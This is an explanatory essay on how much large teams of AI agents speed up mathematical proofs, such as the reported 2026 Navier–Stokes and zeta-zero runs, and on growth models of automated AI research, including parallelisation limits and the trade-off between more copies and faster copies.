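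Suppose ten routes to a proof look equally promising, only one works, and a group of agents needs a week to test each route. One group would take 5.5 weeks on average to find the route that works. Ten groups, each testing a different route, would find it in one week, and ninety more groups would have no new route to test.

Now suppose the route that works is the fourth version of an idea, and each version depends on how the previous one failed. One group, testing one version a week, needs four weeks. Extra groups can help only by guessing how a version will fail and starting on the next one early. If each failure could suggest any of ten changes, it takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 groups to test the first version and every possible second and third version in the same week. The fourth version takes another week, so 111 groups are only twice as fast as one. Making each group larger may help more,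 if its members can share the work of testing a version.

### A failed route that led to a theorem

The Riemann zeta function helps describe how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of its zeros (the points where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. In a second session, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 *subagents* (agents that another agent starts and instructs). They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

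A crucial idea came from a single subagent, whose transcript is in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). Claude had asked it for an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line and told it which quantity to calculate. After about 50 minutes, the subagent concluded that this quantity was useless because it was zero wherever anyone could compute it. An hour and a half later, it had reversed the method, counting positive terms instead of negative ones, and found that at least half of the zeros must be *on* the line. A follow-up run the next morning raised this proportion to two thirds.

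The subagent's instructions also depended on earlier work, because Claude had based them on the report of another subagent that had failed at a different task. The final result therefore took a chain of at least four pieces of work, each using the one before. Claude launched three other new ideas in the same batch, but they didn't shorten this chain. The order was not strictly necessary, since a luckier agent might have counted the positive terms from the start, even though the instructions didn't suggest it.

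### The Navier–Stokes run

A month later, OpenAI used a much larger team of agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the agents found a flow that breaks down in this way.

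OpenAI began on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few others, some of them easier. It divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some Navier–Stokes groups had to prove that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while others had to find a smooth outside force that makes a flow break down.

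A group of nearly 100 agents made the first breakthrough. In about 50 hours, they proved that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to start from. During the run it also switched them to a further-trained version of the model.

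OpenAI's researchers encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. They later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and put them into new prompts. A group that had received such prompts, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

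In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down even with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported on his blog. At least some of the groups that tried to prove the opposite were therefore probably working on a false statement, which no number of agents could have proved.

The Euler proof had to be found before agents could use it on Navier–Stokes. If the Euler group started with the first agents, it finished with only about 38 of the 88 hours left. A larger Euler group might have found the proof sooner, but adding Navier–Stokes agents would not have made it available any earlier.

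### Why the proof was hard to divide in advance

The flow the agents found is a shrinking vortex that spins faster and faster inside a calmer flow. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, a Chinese news report, explains how the parts of the construction constrain each other. Where the vortex meets the calmer flow, the momentum doesn't balance. An outside force could supply the missing momentum, but that force would also grow without limit, which the problem forbids. Rapid ripples in the fluid have to carry it instead, and they can do so only in certain directions.

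If the missing momentum points in any other direction, stronger ripples don't help, and somebody has to change the vortex. The vortex may then no longer match the flow outside it. A proof attempt can therefore look sound for dozens of steps and fail near the end because of a problem in its early steps.

The work is much easier to divide now that the proof exists. Other mathematicians have since written a two-part treatment. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs a flow whose leftover error has an acceptable form, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) uses ripples to correct the error. One team can work on the flow while another works on the correction, once both know which errors are acceptable. In September, the agents also had to work out which errors those were.

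The agents had earlier work to build on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method for making flows break down under an irregular force, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended it to smooth forces for simpler equations. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Buckmaster says that OpenAI used the same broad approach as he and Alpöge did, which "almost nobody" else was working on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. If the model did have a hint about which approach to take, part of the any-heads search was already done, and the run is weaker evidence that a large team can find an approach.

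### How much did each agent do?

OpenAI reports that the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. With 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens (roughly ten million words) and 270 messages each. The zeta run used 31 million tokens in total, or about half a million per subagent, so the average Navier–Stokes agent wrote about 25 times as much as the average zeta subagent.

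Splitting the problem among 10,000 agents therefore didn't leave each one with only a small share of the work. If every agent worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second throughout and sent a message about every 20 minutes. If most of them worked only for the last 38 hours, those agents each wrote about 95 tokens a second.

The average doesn't show how long the chain of ordered steps was. An agent might have written 13 million tokens developing one argument or making hundreds of short attempts that all failed. New agents may also have replaced old ones during the run, in which case each wrote less. The only firm limit is that the ordered steps fitted into 88 hours.

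Formalisation added 17 hours to the search. If a larger team had found the proof ten times as fast, the search would have taken 8.8 hours and the whole project 25.8 hours instead of 105, making it only about four times as fast overall. Many agents can share formalisation too, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, and they can start on finished lemmas before the rest of a proof is ready.

### What smaller efforts found

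Other AI-assisted proofs from 2026 came from smaller teams, or from one or two people working with a model.

| Result | Who found it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 67.2% of zeta zeros on the line | About 60 subagents | A day and a half |
| Euler breakdown, no force | Nearly 100 agents | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, smooth force | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | One researcher's AI system | Third day of the run |
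| Euler breakdown, smooth force | Two mathematicians with Claude and Codex | Part of a year-long project |
| Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician with Claude | About six weeks |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had the Euler result by mid-August, along with a similar one for related equations. Their collaboration had lasted about a year, but Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all of this work in a month. In November they proved the version of Navier–Stokes without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. By then they could read OpenAI's proof and use newer models, so the two efforts aren't a fair comparison of team sizes.

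The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer only on problems with some special structure. *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), a Czech report on Root.cz, describes how David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence gave the conjecture to a research system that Turturean had built. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof built on earlier papers by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its main new step was an inequality that came from a special way of pairing up inputs.

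The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on a longer series of discoveries. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* calls a stepping stone. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's own timeline starts with an OpenAI result from the same day. The timeline ends on November 16 with a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and Claude then supplied most of the steps needed to apply them to the real problem.

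Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the finished proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Writing that much presumably took many agents, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But a large team could not have written out the later ideas in October, because nobody had them yet.

The times in the table have no clear connection with team size. Size may still make a difference, since people give larger teams harder problems. The table also lists only successes. A large team that found nothing would be less likely to announce it, and OpenAI's run included several Millennium problems that the agents didn't solve that week.

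### Four thousand problems at once

The same number of agents can instead work on separate problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on October 6, 2026, in what mathematicians call "The Drop". The release had 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, though OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

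That is a success rate of about 9%. The problems are independent, so 4,000 agents could each attempt one without communicating, and the whole set would take as long as the slowest attempt. Adding workers raises the number of results per week almost in proportion, until there are as many workers as problems, but it doesn't make any particular proof arrive sooner.

Extra attempts could solve some of the other 3,600 or so problems. If all 4,000 problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve about 62%. Experience with repeated sampling suggests a much lower figure, because the model probably has almost no chance on many of the problems.

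Separate problems can also be far cheaper to solve. In August an earlier OpenAI model solved ten open problems with tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that all the tokens in the September run, including those spent on other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. On that basis Navier–Stokes alone cost about $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the average for the ten problems. The prices are for different models, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

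With so many results, checking becomes the slow part. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, and people have to read the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same problem when they put groups of ordinary coding agents to work on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science. They gave the agents no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review in months. Adding agents at that stage only lengthens the queue of unchecked results, unless the agents can also check them.

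### Do large teams save time or solve harder problems?

The Navier–Stokes run could mean either that a team of 10,000 agents can solve problems a few agents never could, or that it can only solve them sooner.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the proof and the new model most of the rest. He said he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, according to Understanding AI. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

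Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest the same thing. Going from one agent to ten produced the largest gain. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. OpenAI's Euler proof also shows that a hundred agents can make a major discovery without thousands more.

The evidence that teams can do more than save time comes mainly from Park and colleagues, whose team of agents that shared information finished a puzzle game that no single agent ever finished. Something similar may have happened with Navier–Stokes when OpenAI passed ideas between groups. If the winning group needed an idea it would not have found alone, a small team might have stayed stuck indefinitely. Otherwise, the groups were only racing each other. Someone could investigate this by tracing the proof's main ideas back through the 2.7 million messages.

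The two interpretations are hard to separate when the time saved is very long. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work. If none of that work was wasted, ten agents would need ten years to do the same amount, but nobody would have to wait that long because models improve in the meantime. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their stronger theorem eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents found their proof. They had the advantage of OpenAI's work, but their success suggests that a small team with newer models might have finished months after the large one rather than years.

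### The missing comparison

Nobody has given the same model the same open problem with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Without this comparison, a single time of 88 hours is very little evidence of how much the extra agents helped. Suppose part of the search had to be done in order and the agents could split the rest perfectly. Ten thousand agents would take 88 hours if the ordered part took 80 hours and the rest took 80,000 agent-hours, but also if the ordered part took 8 hours and the rest took 800,000 agent-hours.

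| Agents | 80 hours in order | 8 hours in order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 37 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 6.7 days | 34 days |
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |

Brown's guess that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well fits if 80 of the hours were ordered. The 1,000 agents would then take less than twice as long as the larger group and use less than a fifth of the agent-hours. With only 8 ordered hours, they would take nine times as long as the larger group.

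Each team size would need several runs, because luck has a large effect on how long a search takes. If finishing times follow an exponential distribution, two runs with identical teams will differ by at least a factor of two two-thirds of the time. But several runs with 10,000 agents would be extremely expensive, and most runs with ten agents would have to stop before they finished.

The Euler problem would make a more practical test. A hundred agents solved it in about 50 hours, which is 5,000 agent-hours, so ten agents might need about three weeks. If the Euler agents wrote tokens at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, a run would cost a little under $40,000 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Ten runs at each of the four team sizes would cost about $1.5 million, if larger teams needed no more tokens in total. The model would have to date from before the proofs came out,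 and the agents would need to be kept from anything published since.

Some small teams would still run out of time, and it can be hard to tell a slow team from one that is permanently stuck. Since there are now published proofs, researchers could count how many of the lemmas in them each team had found by the deadline. This count would miss progress by teams taking a different approach, but a team that keeps finding these lemmas is probably just slow, and more agents or more time should help it.

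## How far can research be sped up by adding AI researchers?

Unlike a proof, research in a whole field is never finished, so the natural measure of its speedup is the rate of progress with many researchers divided by the rate with few. In economists' usual model, multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the rate of progress by n^λ. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means that extra researchers add less, for example because they repeat each other's work.

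| λ | Rate with 1,000 times as many researchers | Rate with a million times as many | Increase in researchers that doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 16 times | 32 times |

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and AI could add millions more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model generates about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of AI research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level models need no more computing power to run than today's models.

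### Progress that adds researchers

AI research is unusual because its results can increase the number of researchers. If a better program lets a model run on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such savings to population growth. Without them, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in this type of growth model a fixed number can't sustain exponential progress.

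In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort and c is a constant:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β.

The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research and E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ-β). Progress then accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1.

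Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

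A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe for identical copies. It means doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But two copies can't be much more than twice as fast as one that works well, since one copy could do both sets of tasks in turn. People may gain more than this by specialising, since nobody can learn every skill. A likelier explanation for the high estimate is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate includes some of its effect. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem.

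The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ because it depends mainly on how fast software has improved compared with how fast research effort has grown. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how soon depends on λ too. The next table keeps r at their estimate of 1.39 and starts with their doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed by then |
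|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 years | 370 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7 years | 15 million times |
| 0.2 | 9 years | About 10^18 times |

With a low λ, software may reach its physical limits long before progress becomes ten times as fast.

### A curve without a ceiling

However small λ is, n^λ has no upper limit, so with enough researchers a year of progress would take a minute. But an ordered task can only be sped up so far, because every step needs at least one round.

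The difference can be hard to see in small teams. If a task is a long chain of steps, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds at each step, a hundred workers are 95 times as fast as one. That fits a λ of 0.99 almost perfectly. Extending the same curve to a million workers would give a speedup of about 860,000, but the true speedup is 1,000, which ten thousand workers would already reach.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fails for extremely large amounts of research, partly because researchers must solve some problems in sequence. Economists have checked such equations mostly against growth of a few percent a year.

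### Trammell's argument

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, has worked out what happens if research has such a ceiling. Trammell starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, since it can do everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results.

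Two things limit how much adding AI researchers can speed up research. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more computers allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. Second, researchers have to coordinate by choosing plans that don't overlap, learning from each other's results and moving to whatever looks promising. They can't avoid coordinating by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. If a model had 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store that held them all.

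Trammell uses *parallelization technology* to mean whatever lets researchers divide work, carry it out together and recombine it, such as software for running teams of agents. At any moment, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the most that this technology can put to use. Raising that limit takes research, which is subject to the same limit.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than this ceiling did. If so, we can't tell from historical data where the ceiling is, because it has never limited research for long.

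What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it makes no difference and the usual models hold.
- If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough, progress accelerates less sharply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

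Adding such a ceiling to Chan and colleagues' equation gives a rough estimate of how fast the ceiling must rise for progress to keep accelerating. Each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling must also raise the number who can usefully work together by more than 65%. At exactly 65% the growth rate stays constant, and below that it falls.

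Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, and mainly objects to forecasts of its timing that leave out the ceiling.

### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The suggested problem is to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Programmers already compete at this, so the agents' results can be compared with human records.

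AI agents do well on the NanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps NanoGPT needs. After about 10,000 runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The runs used about 14,000 hours of chip time, so about 40 chips were busy at once on average. This shows that the speedrun is a practical test, but Prime Intellect didn't compare different numbers of agents.

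Progress might slow in a large group because the agents divide the work badly or because they have used up the easy improvements. One way to separate these causes is to compare ten agents working for a day with one agent working for ten days. Both do ten agent-days of work on the same problem, so if the lone agent gets further, the difference comes from working in parallel. The comparison also has to account for chip time, since ten agents that share one agent's chips may fall behind only because they are waiting for experiments to run.

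Trammell's underlying paper also suggests looking through the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time, and the history looks like a separable all-heads task. If an improvement helps only after an earlier one is in place, researchers probably had to find the two in order, and the history looks like an ordered all-heads task.

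### Naam's case against large teams

Naam, who thinks extra agents mostly save time, argued in October 2026 that adding agents improves results on harder problems much less than a power law predicts. He finds the gains are logarithmic or weaker. If gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from one to ten. If gains are weaker than logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the last.

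Naam contrasts this with two models of self-improving AI. In Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. The other model is Chan and colleagues' equation, with its factor of 2.6. Naam says both rely on assumptions about what additional researchers produce. He says the 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes don't support those assumptions, because you can't tell from the size of a team what each extra member contributed.

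If progress rose only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, Naam would be right that self-improvement couldn't run away. Each doubling of software quality would add a fixed amount to research output but raise the difficulty of the next improvement by a fixed percentage, so difficulty would soon grow faster than output.

But a score on a test is not a rate of progress. Imagine a test of 50 problems. Ten take between 1 and 10 agent-hours, ten take between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Suppose also that agents divide the work perfectly, so that a team of n is exactly n times as fast as one agent on every problem. With ten hours to work, they score:

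| Agents | Agent-hours available | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 |

The score rises logarithmically and then stops, even though λ is exactly 1, so a logarithmic curve like this can't show that λ is low. The curve would look the same if the agents divided the work badly and the problems were closer together in difficulty.

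Naam mainly measures how hard a problem a team can solve, while λ describes how fast the team works. Connecting the two would require giving the smaller teams more time to see whether they catch up. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, teams of 10 and 30 agents did catch up with teams of 100, which suggests that much of the gap at the deadline was due to speed.

Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that its researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. λ would be about 0.1 if tokens stood for researchers and experiments for progress, but neither is a good substitute. The supply of chips limits the number of experiments, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better ones.

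His more serious point is that self-improvement may need new concepts, and that copies of today's models may be unable to find them. If so, p (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) is zero for those concepts, and adding copies doesn't help, regardless of λ. Naam admits that there is little data. His chart also extends curves from teams of around a hundred agents to a billion agents, which is as risky as extending a power law.

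In his earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the whole feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached that threshold, but they think recent models are getting close.

### Could AI researchers work together better than people?

The power λ is based on human researchers, and AI copies differ from them. A new employee needs months to learn a project, while a new copy can start with everything that another copy has read. Copies can also share code and experiment records without meetings. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI will cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. That number would still have a limit, though a higher one.

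Agents may also become better at teamwork because companies train them for it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) compares the instructions then given to agent teams to "let's think step by step", a phrase people had to add to their questions until later training made it unnecessary. For example, the prompt for Anthropic's research tool told the lead agent how many helpers to use. Epoch AI expected agents to learn to decide this for themselves through trial and error. The leader of the thousand-agent Fermat team did organise its helpers without detailed instructions.

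The research tool did 90.2% better than a single agent in one of Anthropic's tests, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI notes that large gains may be limited to tasks whose parts need little shared context, and that nobody knows how many tasks are like that.

Separately trained AI copies could take more varied approaches than people do, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. At present, their approaches are less varied than people's. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it.

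Two people argued about the same point in a forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote. One argued that copying a talented researcher, called Ava in the example, should give better returns than hiring, because a laboratory that keeps hiring eventually has to take weaker researchers, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first. The other replied that all the researchers in a company of Avas would share her blind spots. Both can be right, depending on the number of copies. The first few can work on Ava's backlog of good ideas, but the ten-thousandth may have nothing to try that another copy hasn't tried.

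Variety also makes it harder for copies to share what they learn. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can all share what any one of them gains from further training. A commenter objected that this stops working once copies train on different tasks. Nobody can simply merge a million specialised models into one that has all their skills.

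Better teamwork and more varied ideas would raise λ or the ceiling, but they wouldn't remove the steps that have to wait for an earlier result.

### More copies or faster copies

A company with more computing power can run more copies of a model or try to make each copy think faster. Both work equally well for tasks that can be divided among copies, but only faster thinking speeds up a chain of thought in which each idea depends on the last.

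Suppose a project takes one researcher 950 days. Of these, 100 are thinking that must be done in order, 800 are thinking that a team could share, and 50 are experiments that run one after another while everyone waits. Each of the last three rows adds 900 times as much thinking:

| Researchers | Days |
|---|---|
| 1 at normal speed | 950 |
| 900 at normal speed | 151 |
| 30, each 30 times as fast | 54 |
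| 1, 900 times as fast | 51 |

The 900 extra-fast days of thought in the last row hardly improve on 30 copies at 30 times the speed, because experiments already take up most of the time. Extra speed also tends to cost more than extra copies, since chips usually produce more tokens in total when they serve many copies slowly.

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern considers how fast a single copy of a model could think. On a specialised chip, a mid-sized model wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second. Gwern would not be surprised if this fell to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup. Part of the gain would come from hardware, such as chips with one model's weights built into the circuits, run at high speed while immersed in coolant. Much of it would come from shorter reasoning and programming languages that need fewer tokens, which would reduce the number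 of steps that must be done in order.

Gwern's figure is for a small program, and a stripped-down model that writes it in 10 milliseconds may not be much use for research. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day of AI research is more relevant. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes that much in 83 minutes, about 6 times as fast as a person who takes eight hours. At 1,500 tokens a second, it takes under six minutes, or 86 times as fast.

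One forum writer predicted that faster copies of an AI will matter far more than extra ones. New ideas build on old ones, the writer argued, so many copies working at once produce many untested ideas, while a fast copy can test each idea and use the result for the next. The writer first thought that models could run 30,000 times as fast as a person talks, but cut this to about 100 times after a reader pointed out that the original figure was for one layer of a neural network, and a model has many.

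A 100-fold speedup is still enough for 10,000 years of thought in a century. But the argument deliberately covers only fields where a test takes less than a second and costs less than a cent. It also assumes a model that keeps making progress for that long, and Gwern's essay treats intelligence and speed as only partly interchangeable.

### Experiments that must run their course

Most AI research doesn't have one-second tests. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The companies would have 900 times as much thinking, while their computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If the speedup is written as 900^λ, λ is between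 0.1 and 0.44.

Most of the five researchers interviewed said the main limit was the running time of experiments. The sample is small and the interviews took place in March 2024, but their reasons don't depend on how good the models are. Small experiments would speed up most, because people spend more time writing the code for them than running them. Large experiments would speed up less, and small ones can't always replace them, because some methods work only at a large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human ratings, which improved GPT-3 but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

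Training a new model is the longest of these steps. According to Chan and colleagues, a run can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a three-month run, and researchers had to study each generation before designing the next, they could produce at most four a year. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks, which is too short for each improvement to wait for a full training run. Researchers would have to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or make training much faster, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

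Better researchers can also get by with fewer experiments. If a question takes four rounds of month-long experiments, a researcher who thinks instantly still needs four months, while one who chooses experiments well enough to skip two rounds needs two months. AI models are getting better at choosing experiments, which gets more research progress out of the same computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that this advantage doubles with every 4.6 points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score of general ability. Better choices may not save time and computing power equally, because an agent can use fewer chips by running fewer experiments side by side and still need just as many rounds.
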